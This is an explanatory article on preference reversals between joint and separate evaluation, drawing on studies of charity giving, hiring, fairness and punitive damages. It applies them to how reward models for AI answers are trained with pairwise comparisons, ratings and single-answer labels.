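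Even if people value a small and a large quantity equally when they see each alone, a reversal can still occur if the options differ in some other way. Suppose a plan to save 2,000 birds comes with an appealing photograph and a plan to save 200,000 doesn't. People who see only one plan may pay more for the smaller one because they respond to the photograph but not to the number of birds. People who see both may care more about the additional 198,000 birds. This fits a pattern that *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* finds in earlier research, in which people who compare options take longer and reason more from quantities and less from feelings.

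People respond to a quantity in isolation when they can read it as a proportion. Hsee and colleagues describe two hypothetical programs. One would save 20% of the 50,000 endangered birds in a forest, and the other would save 80% of the 5,000 in a smaller forest. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second saves 4,000, but they expect the second to get more support when each person sees only one program. Twenty percent sounds low and 80% sounds high whatever the size of the forest, just as a serving of ice cream looks scant or generous depending on the size of its cup.

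Experiments on saving lives support this prediction. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people gave more support to a program that would save a fixed number of lives when fewer lives were at risk. In the same year, Baron found that proportions had more influence when different people judged each option than when people compared the options.

In another hypothetical example, a city official asks a model how to reduce road injuries. One answer recommends a measure that would prevent about 30 injuries a year, and the other recommends one that would prevent about 300 at the same cost. Both answers are clear and well organized. Labelers who each see only one answer may rate the two similarly, because they don't know how many injuries a good road-safety measure prevents. Anyone who sees both will notice that one figure is ten times the other.

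### Adding and averaging

The extra pieces in the dinnerware study included broken ones, but similar reversals occur when all the added items are good, only less good than the original ones. *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (List, 2002) compares a package of 10 valuable baseball cards with a package of 10 valuable cards and 3 less valuable ones. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), people tend to value the smaller package more in separate evaluation and the larger one more in joint evaluation.

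Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose that people average the values of a bundle's items when they judge it alone and add them when they compare it with another bundle. Suppose a judge would give two items 9 points each and a third item 5. Including the third item raises the total from 18 to 23 but lowers the average from 9 to about 7.7. On this account, the third item lowers the bundle's rating in separate evaluation but raises it in joint evaluation.

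This pattern appeared in four studies. In one, law professors assessed candidates for faculty jobs. Adding middle-tier publications to a top-tier one lowered their opinion of a candidate they saw alone but raised it when they saw the same candidate beside another. A further study varied the number of mildly favourable items in a bundle. Each extra item lowered judgments by about the same amount each time in separate evaluation and raised them by about the same amount each time in joint evaluation. A true average would fall by less with each addition, so "averaging" probably describes the direction of the effect well but is not an exact formula for it.

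*Negative Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists' Judgments of Publication Lists* (2017) describes a larger test among experts. The survey drew 378 responses from economists, including some doctoral students, at 44 universities. The researchers randomly assigned them to rate different versions of an invented colleague's publication list on a 10-point scale. One version had eight papers in well-regarded journals, including two papers in the field's five most prestigious journals. Economists who saw only this version gave it an average of 8.1. Those who saw the same eight papers plus six in lower-ranked journals gave an average of 7.6. In a second pair of lists, with no papers in the top five journals, adding six papers lowered the average from 7.0 to 6.3.

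These judges had enough reference information to tell good journals from weak ones easily, since they rated a list made up entirely of lower-ranked papers at 3.2. The effect is therefore harder to attribute to ignorance of what a good publication record looks like. Law professors and economists penalized additional publications despite their expertise, although expertise might protect an ice cream seller from being misled by the size of a cup.

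The economists may have had a reason for their lower ratings, however, since a short list could belong to someone early in a promising career. The researchers report that other economists, who rated both lists together, did not give the shorter list the same benefit of the doubt, and they take this as evidence against the career-stage explanation. Another problem is that the economists had to give one rating for both the person's contributions to the literature and their professional reputation. Six additional useful papers can hardly reduce someone's total contribution, but they could reduce a reputation for publishing only excellent work. Only about 16% of the people invited took part, so the size of the effect among economists in general is uncertain.

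People who put a bundle together seem not to anticipate how others will judge it. Weaver and Garcia's *The Presenter's Paradox* reports that this mismatch leads presenters to include everything favourable they have. In one study, presenters chose to spend more money to make a product bundle look more expensive, but evaluators thought it looked cheaper. A presenter deciding whether to add an item compares the bundle with and without it, which is closer to joint evaluation, while the evaluator sees only the version the presenter chose.

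Suppose a user asks an AI how to speed up an old laptop. One answer gives three fixes that make a large difference, and another gives the same three plus two that help slightly. Labelers who each see only one answer may rate the longer one lower because some of its advice is mediocre. Labelers who see both may prefer the longer one because it offers two more fixes. The parallel with a pack of baseball cards is imperfect, since reading about a minor fix takes time and a user might try it first, so the shorter answer could be better.

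### Shifts that leave the order unchanged

Comparison can also change how good both options look without changing which one people prefer. Hsee and Leclerc (1998) found that low-quality products became more attractive when people saw them together rather than separately, and high-quality products became less attractive. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, they ran six experiments, and the direction of the effect depended on whether people already considered the products better or worse than average for their category.

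The likely reason is a change of reference point. A person who sees one excellent camera alone compares it with an ordinary camera, so it looks better than it would beside another excellent one. A poor camera seen alone is also compared with an ordinary one, so it looks worse than it would beside another poor one. This can happen without any attribute gaining weight relative to another, so Hsee and colleagues treat it as separate from the reversals that evaluability explains.

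The same thing could happen when people judge AI answers. Suppose two strong answers each average 6 out of 7 when labelers see them alone and 5 when labelers see them together. The labelers have become equally harsher on both, so a choice between the answers would not reveal the change. A fall in one answer's rating therefore does not by itself show a reversal, because the other's rating may have fallen just as far.

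## Reversals in fairness, discrimination and moral judgment

Reversals also occur when the competing attributes are themselves values, such as equality, fair treatment or the prevention of harm. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White's original demonstration in 1992 was one such case. As Hsee and colleagues describe it, participants read about two neighbours disputing a vacant lot between their houses and took the side of one of them. The neighbours had to split either the revenue from selling the lot or a tax bill on it. The settlements varied in how much they gave the participant and whether the neighbour got the same amount or more.

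One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave them $500 each. When participants saw the two together, 75% judged the $600 settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

The 71% figure implies that each participant rated both settlements at different times, so remembering one while rating the other may have weakened the reversal. But the switch from choosing to rating could have contributed to it.

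The unequal settlement gives the participant $100 more than the equal one and gives the neighbour $300 more, so a participant who chooses it may be thinking of their own gain or of the total. The choice doesn't by itself show that comparison made people selfish. Similarly, a low rating for the unequal settlement could come from a belief in equality or from annoyance at getting less than the neighbour.

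Bazerman and other colleagues found the same pattern in 1994 with job offers. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) describes one pair of offers that MBA students considered. One job paid $75,000, and the students' classmates also made $75,000. The other paid $85,000, but the classmates made $95,000. Students said they were more likely to accept the equal offer when judging the offers separately, and the higher salary when judging them jointly.

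### Gender stereotypes and past performance

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, compared the influence of a gender stereotype with that of a performance record. Of the 654 American college students in their experiment, some acted as employees and did two paid rounds of a task. The task was either adding two-digit numbers, which people stereotypically associate with men, or finding words in a grid of letters, which they associate with women.

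Other students acted as employers. They learned an employee's gender and first-round score, then chose whether their pay, $1 per correct answer, would depend on that person's second-round score or the score of someone drawn at random. Every employee they considered had scored 9 or 10 in the first round, and employers knew that the average was 10. In separate evaluation they saw one employee. In joint evaluation they saw a man and a woman, one with a score of 10 and the other with 9, and could choose either of them or the random draw.

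First-round scores predicted second-round scores in both tasks, and gender did not. An employer who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had good reason to use the score and ignore gender.

The clearest reversal came in the maths task. Of the employers who saw only a man with a score of 9, 65% chose him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 chose her. When employers saw these two together, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. Having three options instead of two in joint evaluation probably caused some decline, but random choice would only have reduced each employee's share from 50% to 33%. In the word task, employers responded to scores in both separate and joint evaluation.

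Across the two tasks, there is strong evidence that comparing employees made their scores more influential. About 51% of employers chose a below-average performer in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. The evidence that comparison also reduced the influence of stereotypes is weaker. Belonging to the gender favoured by the stereotype raised an employee's chance of selection by 16.5 percentage points in separate evaluation and by about 1 point in joint evaluation, but this difference was only marginally significant. It was no longer reliable once the researchers also allowed the influence of scores to differ between separate and joint evaluation.

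The researchers also checked whether employers simply disliked choosing women for maths or men for word puzzles. In a smaller experiment, 110 employers each saw one employee's second-round score, which would determine their pay. They chose employees from the favoured gender 46% of the time and the others 43%. Employers in the main experiment had apparently used gender to predict performance.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison may encourage more careful reasoning, but they also give an explanation based on learning, in which the second candidate provides information about men and women in general as well as a reference point for judging a score. Suppose an employer predicts a woman's next score by combining her last score with a belief about how well women do at maths. Seeing a woman who scored 10 next to a man who scored 9 gives the employer two pieces of evidence against the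 stereotype instead of one, which may be enough to change the choice. If the man had scored higher, the employer would have much less reason to revise the belief.

### Lives saved and administrative costs

Donors often prefer charities with low overhead, the share of donations spent on administration, though overhead is a poor guide to how much good a charity does. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), Caviola and colleagues asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically donate, up to $500. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 it received on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other spent $50 and saved two. A later experiment with 84 people used environmental charities with the same overheads. The high-overhead charity cut carbon dioxide emissions by 500 tons and the low-overhead one by 200 tons.

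*Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the first experiment with British participants. Half of the 250 recruits considered charities that saved human lives, and the other half considered charities that saved animals. They could give up to £100, and Spiteri passed on 5% of the amounts they named to real charities. The table shows average donations in all four comparisons.

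| Cause | Evaluation mode | High overhead, more effective | Low overhead, less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives, US | Separate | $156 | $254 |
| Human lives, US | Joint | $310 | $102 |
| Carbon dioxide, US | Separate | $129 | $230 |
| Carbon dioxide, US | Joint | $240 | $181 |
| Human lives, UK | Separate | £65 | £79 |
| Human lives, UK | Joint | £65 | £35 |
| Animal lives, UK | Separate | £48 | £62 |
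| Animal lives, UK | Joint | £59 | £41 |

The averages reverse in every comparison, but only the original experiment shows a reliable preference in both joint and separate evaluation. With carbon dioxide, participants preferred low overhead in separate evaluation, but joint evaluation was a tie because the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the British study of human lives, participants clearly preferred the more effective charity in joint evaluation. Their preference for low overhead in separate evaluation was less certain, because a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in eleven. For animal charities, neither preference was reliable on its own. The shift between joint and separate evaluation was reliable in all four comparisons.

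Joint evaluation also differed from separate evaluation in that participants had to split a single budget between the two charities, so giving more to one could mean giving less to the other. Spiteri notes that a wish to be fair to both might also have influenced how people divided the money. That would tend to bring the two amounts closer together and hide part of any preference for effectiveness.

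Caviola and colleagues used four charities in another experiment, with 201 people. Three of the charities saved five lives per $1,000 and had overheads of 5%, 30% and 90%. People who saw only one of these gave an average of $284, $192 and $117 respectively. The fourth charity had 5% overhead and saved only two lives per $1,000, yet people who saw it alone gave $316. With overhead the same, saving more than twice as many lives made no reliable difference to how much people gave.

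When people saw the fourth charity beside one of the others, they favoured the one that saved five lives. When both had 5% overhead, they gave $358 to the more effective charity and $60 to the other. When the more effective charity had 90% overhead, they gave it $241 and the other $161, although this gap was marginal. The researchers call both results reversals, but the result with equal overhead is better described as a tie in separate evaluation and a strong preference in joint evaluation.

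Even when people compared charities, they gave less to an equally effective charity if its overhead was higher. Some donors may value low overhead for its own sake, while others may take high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

A final experiment showed people only one charity but varied how easily they could judge its effectiveness. All 143 participants considered a charity that had 5% overhead and saved two lives. Those who also read that it saved two out of every ten people at risk gave an average of $224, compared with $287 among the others. People seem to have inferred from the ratio that two was a low number. The ratio may also have made them think about the eight people the charity would not save. The researchers did not test whether a favourable ratio would increase donations.

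### Harm done through an intermediary

Paharia and colleagues studied how people judge a company that causes harm through another company. In their first experiment, 150 people recruited online read about a firm that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the firm raised the price to $9. In the other, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. The indirect version was worse for patients.

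People who read one version rated how unethical the first firm had been, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Their ratings averaged 6.85 when the firm raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights. People who read both versions thought, on average, that selling the rights was worse. Their mean rating was 0.94 on a scale from −5 (the direct price rise was much worse) to 5 (the sale was much worse).

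The second experiment, with 165 people, was about a property developer whose land contained toxic waste. The developer either cleaned up 40% of it and built homes, or sold the land to another developer, who built homes without any clean-up. People who saw only one version again condemned the direct action more, by 7.09 to 5.80, while those who saw both judged the sale worse, with an average of 1.17.

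Both experiments used different response scales for joint and separate evaluation. Paharia and colleagues chose to ask people in joint evaluation a directly comparative question. They point out that this made their test stricter, because the two groups had to show reliable preferences in opposite directions. Both groups did, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. The comparative question could still have contributed to it by encouraging people to weigh one harm against the other.

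In later experiments, the researchers kept the amount of harm the same. They concluded that people who reflect on a case excuse indirect harm only to the extent that acting through someone else suggests the actor knew less about the outcome or had less control over it. They also concluded that intuitive judgments are more lenient because people fail to consider why a company might act through another. Comparing the cases may therefore have drawn attention to the company's motives as well as the price of the drug.

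### Penalties judged one at a time

In legal systems, people judge wrongdoing in isolation. A jury usually decides a single case, and American lawyers may not tell jurors what other juries have awarded. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that judging cases in isolation produces punishments that the same people would reject if they saw them together.

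Their explanation extends the account of the cancer and coral reef study to wrongdoing. Someone who judges an extreme business fraud in isolation compares it with other frauds and may be highly outraged, even if they think physical injuries are generally more serious. When they have to compare the fraud with an injury case, both their moral judgments and the punishments they favour can change considerably. The researchers illustrate this with an experiment on punitive damages (payments meant to punish a wrongdoer). They also found that American administrative penalties usually make sense within one area, such as workplace safety, but much less sense when compared across areas.

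Sunstein and colleagues identify a second source of inconsistency, which they call the translation problem. People can agree on how wrong an action was and still name very different fines, because they have no shared way to convert outrage into dollars. The problem comes from the evaluation scale, so showing people two cases together would not necessarily solve it.

People agree less when they rank cases involving different kinds of harm than when they rank cases involving the same kind. Joint evaluation of a fraud and an injury may therefore correct for the influence of category but increase disagreement among judges. That disagreement would appear as noise in a reward model's dataset.

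In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues reply to critics of the argument. They acknowledge that Mark Kelman questions whether coherence is as important as they assume. They also describe the assessment by Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells, who examined real punitive damages, as mixed.

### Three explanations

According to the evaluability hypothesis, reversals occur because some attributes are hard to judge alone. This fits the neighbour study, where a participant who sees one settlement can tell whether it is equal but not whether $600 is a good result. It also fits the charity studies, since people can easily see that an overhead of 5% is near the bottom of its range, but most don't know how many lives a charity should save per $1,000.

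Other results fit the explanation less well. MBA students presumably knew roughly what graduates earn. Hsee and colleagues accept this and suggest that a second offer made the salaries even easier to judge. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because comparison makes almost any number a little easier to judge. Employers in the hiring experiment knew the average score, the kind of reference information that helped people judge Jane's exam results. They could see that 9 was below average, yet in separate evaluation they did not reliably prefer employees who had scored 10. They may have thought one point was too small to matter.

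Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed a different explanation in 1998. They distinguish between attributes people want to consider and those people think they should consider. They argue that wants have more influence when people judge one option alone, and shoulds have more when they compare options. In the neighbour study, they classify equality as the want and money as the should. The want here is probably a gut reaction to getting less than the neighbour, rather than a sense of duty to be fair.

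Hsee and colleagues find this explanation appealing for conflicts between money and fairness, but object that the want and the should are often hard to identify in advance. In the study of programmers, neither grades nor experience is obviously a want. If researchers decide which is which after seeing the results, the account can explain any reversal. It also doesn't explain why information about the range of distortion removed the reversal in the CD-changer study.

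Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, combine evaluability with justifiability, or whether people believe they should base a decision on an attribute. They predict that an attribute will have more influence in joint evaluation if it is justifiable but hard to judge alone, such as whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs. They also predict that an attribute will have more influence in separate evaluation if it is easy to judge but hard to justify using, such as whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination.

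Most reversal studies cannot test the second prediction because their options differ in two ways. If preference shifts from one candidate to another, people may have given more weight to experience, less to grades, or both. Li and Hsee instead varied one attribute at a time. They ran four experiments, including one in a natural setting and one that manipulated evaluability and justifiability independently. The results supported both predictions.

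| Explanation | What gains influence in joint evaluation | What happens to the attribute that is easy to judge alone | What should weaken the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluability | Attributes that are hard to judge alone | It keeps its influence but faces more competition | Reference information |
| Want/should | Attributes people think they should consider | It loses influence if it is a want | Less freedom to follow wants when judging alone |
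| Justifiability | Justifiable attributes that are hard to judge alone | It loses influence if people think they shouldn't use it | Reference information, or a change in what people consider legitimate |

The last column is partly inferred from the theories. Experiments on CD changers and charities support the evaluability entry. Li and Hsee varied the two properties independently, which is relevant to the justifiability entry.

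The charity and hiring studies help separate these explanations. Overhead still influenced donors when they compared charities, as justifiability would predict if donors consider it a legitimate concern. The influence of gender almost disappeared in joint evaluation, which justifiability would also predict, since many employers would be embarrassed to use gender. Evaluability alone doesn't explain why gender would lose influence, although the evidence that it did is only marginal.

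Ambiguity may connect the accounts. Hsee proposed in *Elastic Justification* that people are more influenced by factors they know they shouldn't consider when the legitimate factors are open to interpretation. An employer who sees only a man with a score of 9 can tell himself that 9 is good enough, but this is harder when he also sees a woman who scored 10.

### Which values gain from comparison

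Comparison seemed to make people more principled only in some studies. It led them to overlook gender, save more lives and condemn a company for the greater harm, but in the neighbour and job-offer studies it moved them away from equality and towards a larger payment for themselves.

| Study | Counted for more in joint evaluation | Counted for less, relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Own payoff | Equality |
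| Job offers | Own salary | Equality with classmates |
| Hiring | Past performance | Gender stereotype |
| Charities | Lives saved | Low overhead |
| Indirect harm | Size of the harm | Whether the company acted directly |

The attributes that gained influence are all amounts, which people can easily rank when they see two side by side. Whether comparison favoured the more moral attribute depended largely on which attribute the researchers expressed as an amount. If the neighbour study had instead offered a choice between a familiar personal benefit and a reduction in the number of people treated unfairly, evaluability would predict that comparison increases the influence of fairness.

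The same uncertainty applies to values in AI answers. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer is encouraging and mentions the flaw briefly, while the other is blunt and explains it in detail. If labelers want to reward encouragement but think they should reward useful criticism, the want/should account predicts that judging the answers side by side will help the blunt one. But some labelers may believe they should reward kindness, so it is hard to say in advance which quality labelers will think they should reward.

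If developers instruct labelers not to let flattery affect their judgments, labelers have less justification for rewarding it. Li and Hsee's account predicts that flattery would then sway labelers less when they compare answers than when they rate each one alone, provided they can recognize it in both cases. If the instructions list a friendly tone among the qualities to reward, the account gives no reason to expect that difference.

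## What each format writes into the reward

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the judgments in its training data. Each kind of judgment needs its own loss, and that loss limits what a score can mean. Independently of the loss, the evaluation mode (joint or separate) changes how much each quality of an answer counts in the judgments the model has to fit.

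### Three losses

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model (1952) to choices between answers. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for each pair in the dataset is:

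−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's.

Ratings call for regression. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took ratings from 1 to 7, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and penalized the squared error:

(σ(r(A)) − rating)²

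Here σ only maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. With enough data, σ(r(A)) approaches the average rating that judges give to answers like A.

For single answers marked good or bad, such as those with a thumbs up or down, one option is the loss that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, but it still implies a score. In this case r(A) is the logarithm of how many times likelier the language model is to write A than it was before this stage of training. If good and bad labels have equal weight, the loss is:

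1 − σ(c·(r(A) − z)) for an answer marked good

σ(c·(r(A) − z)) for an answer marked bad

The constant c controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z is how far the language model has moved from its starting point, averaged over everything it might write. A good label therefore pushes an answer's score above the model's usual level, and a bad label pushes it below. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the others the model could give. This roughly approximates the standard a person has in mind in separate evaluation.

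*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels. Logistic regression would score an answer that 60% of people approve of lower than one that 95% approve of. But if z stays fixed and nothing else limits the scores, KTO keeps raising both, because each answer has more good labels than bad. KTO therefore learns which label is in the majority more readily than it learns the size of that majority.

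Single-answer labels can also come from comparisons. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues made these labels from preference pairs by marking the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad.

### Differences, levels and strength

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt show only how the answers differ. Suppose judges would rate two answers to one prompt 6 and 5, and two answers to another prompt 3 and 2. If choices depend only on the gap between ratings, both pairs produce the same pattern of choices, and the data don't show that both answers to the second prompt are poor. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the second prompt would not change any predicted choice. A trained network will still score each prompt's answers around some overall level, but that level is only a by-product of how the network generalizes.

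Unlike comparisons, ratings record how good each answer is, which helps when a system must decide whether even the best available answer is good enough to send. However, a harsh labeler who takes a point off everything lowers the ratings, while that labeler's choices in comparisons stay the same. People also tend to judge a single option against others of its kind, as in the study of the scarf and the coat, so a 6 for a limerick and a 6 for legal advice may not mean the same thing.

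Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the mathematics doesn't require both answers in a pair to come from the same prompt. Comparing answers across prompts would tie together the reward levels of different prompts, but labelers would have to answer odd questions, such as whether a limerick is better than a paragraph on tax.

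Choices also don't record how much better the winner is. Suppose every labeler prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake. Because the choices are unanimous, Bradley–Terry training pushes the two scores far apart, while average ratings might differ by only a fraction of a point. A large gap between pairwise scores means that labelers agreed on which answer was better, though the difference in quality may be minor.

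Developers can ask annotators how strong each preference is and build the answer into the loss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Multiplying each pair's loss by its grade raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, from 91.5 to 92.7. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings of answers from the same dataset scored 93.0. Annotators saw both answers when they gave those ratings, so the experiment compares losses and response scales within joint evaluation. It suggests that the choice of loss only modestly affects how well a model picks the better answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned from separate ratings.

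A plain Bradley–Terry loss cannot use pairs that judges call equal, so Bansal and colleagues removed them before training. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators choose a tie, but they dropped pairs for which several annotators' grades averaged out to no preference, which happened in 22% of cases. A coarse rating scale, by contrast, creates ties even where annotators have a preference. Annotators in this study consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

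Labelers usually compare any given answer only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, which had collected 1.7 million comparisons of just 130 language models. A reward model can't estimate a score for each answer from a single vote, so it has to learn which features tend to win across many pairs and apply that to new answers. Most of what it can learn from labelers is therefore how much weight they give each feature, and that weight changes between joint and separate evaluation.

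### A model with two attributes

A small invented model shows how this works. Nobody has measured its numbers on real AI answers. Each answer has two attributes, scored from 0 to 10. The first, h, is hard to judge alone, like completeness. The second, e, is easy to judge alone, like a friendly tone. Judges who see several answers together weigh the attributes by w_h and w_e:

Joint score = w_h·h + w_e·e

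Judges who see one answer care about the same things in the same proportions, but without a reference point they treat h as closer to a neutral value of 5 than it really is, by a factor k between 0 and 1:

Separate score = w_h·(5 + k·(h − 5)) + w_e·e

If k is 1, the two scores are identical. If k is 0, h has no effect, much like Jane's exam score among students who knew only that higher scores were better.

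Suppose answer A leads another answer by Δh on the hard attribute and trails it by Δe on the easy one. A wins in joint evaluation if w_h·Δh is greater than w_e·Δe. It loses in separate evaluation if k·w_h·Δh is less than w_e·Δe. The preference reverses when both are true:

k·w_h·Δh < w_e·Δe < w_h·Δh

For a reversal to occur, the easy attribute must outweigh the muted version of the hard one but not the full version. The range of possible reversals widens as k falls. The neutral value cancels out of this condition, so it shifts the ratings without changing which answer wins.

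Let w_h be 0.6, w_e be 0.4 and k be 0.2. Answer A is thorough but dry, C is warm but thin, and B is in between.

| Answer | h (hard to judge alone) | e (easy to judge alone) | Joint score | Separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.56 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.28 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.36 |

A leads C by 5 on the hard attribute and trails by 6 on the easy one. The three terms in the condition are 0.6, 2.4 and 3.0, so the preference between A and C reverses. The preference between A and B also reverses. C beats B in both modes because B's lead of 1 on the hard attribute is too small to offset trailing by 3 on the easy one.

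Best-of-3 picks A when the reward model has learned the joint scores, but picks C and ranks A last when it has learned the separate scores. The judges' underlying weights are the same in both cases, but in separate evaluation the effective weight on h falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The easy attribute therefore goes from counting two-thirds as much as the hard one to more than three times as much.

A and C would tie in separate evaluation if k were 0.8, and no reversal would occur above that. If labelers chose at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the joint scores, they would pick A over C about 65% of the time. The other 35% of votes would be noise, but with enough comparisons the model would still recover the joint order.

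Changing the loss would not undo the reversal. If judges rated A, B and C side by side, a regression model would learn to put A first. If a developer turned separate ratings into "chosen" and "rejected" pairs, a Bradley–Terry model would learn to put C first.

### How optimization widens the gap

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score minus β times the kind of drift penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the known solution, in which π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y:

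new probability of y ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels out. The levels that ratings carry therefore don't affect the ideal result of this training, but the weights on h and e affect it greatly.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write A, B or C. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

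| β | A, trained on joint scores | A, trained on separate scores | C, trained on joint scores | C, trained on separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 11% | 30% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2% | 22% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | over 99% |

The two language models are hard to tell apart when optimization is weak, but at a β of 0.2, one nearly always writes the thorough answer and the other the warm one. Their odds of writing A rather than C differ by a factor of exp(2.4/β), which is about 11 when β is 1 and about 120 when β is 0.5. The 2.4 is the part of A's lead on completeness that judges miss when they see A alone.

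The table assumes both rewards use the same units. In practice, pairwise scores measure log-odds of winning and pointwise scores measure rating points, so the same β can produce a stronger push with one than with the other, though the direction would not change.

Best-of-n also becomes more selective as n grows. Suppose h and e are independent and normally distributed across a model's answers, with equal spread. Keeping the best of 16 answers by joint score raises h, the hard attribute, by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, while keeping the best by separate score raises it by about 0.5.

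The result is worse if the attributes compete, as they might when a friendly preamble takes space from content. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, choosing the best of 16 by separate score lowers h by about 0.4 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 64 lowers it by about 0.5, so extra search makes the answers less complete. Choosing by joint score still raises h, by about 1.3 standard deviations for the best of 16 and 1.8 for the best of 64. With these weights, choosing by separate score makes answers less complete once the correlation falls below −0.3.

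### When comparison adds something irrelevant

The joint score has looked like the better guide so far only because of the model's assumption that everything judges notice in a comparison is relevant. Comparison can also draw attention to a difference that should not count. For example, a judge may not notice an answer's assertive tone when reading it alone, but may notice it beside a less assertive answer and slightly favour the more assertive one.

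If an answer gains 0.1 in joint score for each point by which it is more assertive than the other, an answer that deserves 5.4 but is 4 points more assertive gains 0.4 and beats one that deserves 5.6. The same 4 points would not have been enough for C to beat A, because A leads by 0.6. A small distraction like this mostly changes the winner in near-ties, which may be common when both answers come from the same language model.

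The format can push judges towards such details. Wang and colleagues didn't let annotators rate two valid answers as equally good, partly to make them look more closely at small differences. Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree removes some near-ties, but keeps those where the same irrelevant detail sways everyone.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training cannot filter out a bias of this kind. If labelers have a consistent taste for something, such as a familiar format, a single score can represent it perfectly by adding a fixed bonus to each answer. The reward model then fits the labels well, and the bonus becomes part of the reward. If the taste is for assertiveness, reinforcement learning can make every answer more assertive, including those where assertiveness would never have changed a labeler's vote. Ratings of single answers would leave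 this bonus out if judges do overlook tone when they see an answer alone.

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people do focus on the details that differ. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as a single score per model implies, so a predicted 70% win rate becomes about 76%. Similar models also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. Votes tended to be more decisive when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and format. This fits the idea that voters compare near-copies on the few points that separate them, though it doesn't show whether those points were trivial. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesise that the same happens with the answer pairs used to train reward models.

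### When the weights depend on the pair

The two-attribute model gives h and e the same weights in every comparison. If the weights actually depend on which answers appear together, no single set of scores can match all the choices.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proposes that people compare two items only on the features that differ most. Its model uses the Bradley–Terry formula but calculates each item's score from those features alone. The simplest version uses only the feature with the largest difference.

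Under this rule, labelers compare answers A and B above on completeness, where the gap is 4 points, and A wins by 2.4. They compare B and C on tone, and C wins by 1.2. They also compare A and C on tone, because the two differ by 6 points on tone and 5 on completeness, and C wins by 2.4. No set of scores can match all three margins, because putting C ahead of A by 2.4 and A ahead of B by 2.4 would put C ahead of B by 4.8 instead of 1.2.

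A developer who collected only two of the three pairs would never notice the contradiction, because scores can always fit two pairs exactly. The learned scores would depend on which two pairs the developer collected. The table sets the lowest score in each row to zero.

| Pairs in the dataset | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 | A, C, B |
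| A–B and A–C | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 | C, A, B |
| A–C and B–C | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | C, B, A |

The thorough answer comes first, second or last, although the labelers and their values are the same throughout.

Bower and Balzano tested their idea on data that other researchers had collected about the shapes of American legislative districts. People judged which of two districts was more compact. They chose one district over a second every time, and the second over a third 67% of the time. They should therefore have chosen the first over the third almost every time, but they did so only 70% of the time. In other data, people ranked larger groups of districts. For 4 of the 20 pairs that appeared in both kinds of data, the district that usually won the direct comparison typically ranked below the other in the larger groups. The sample is small, so some of these reversals could be noise.

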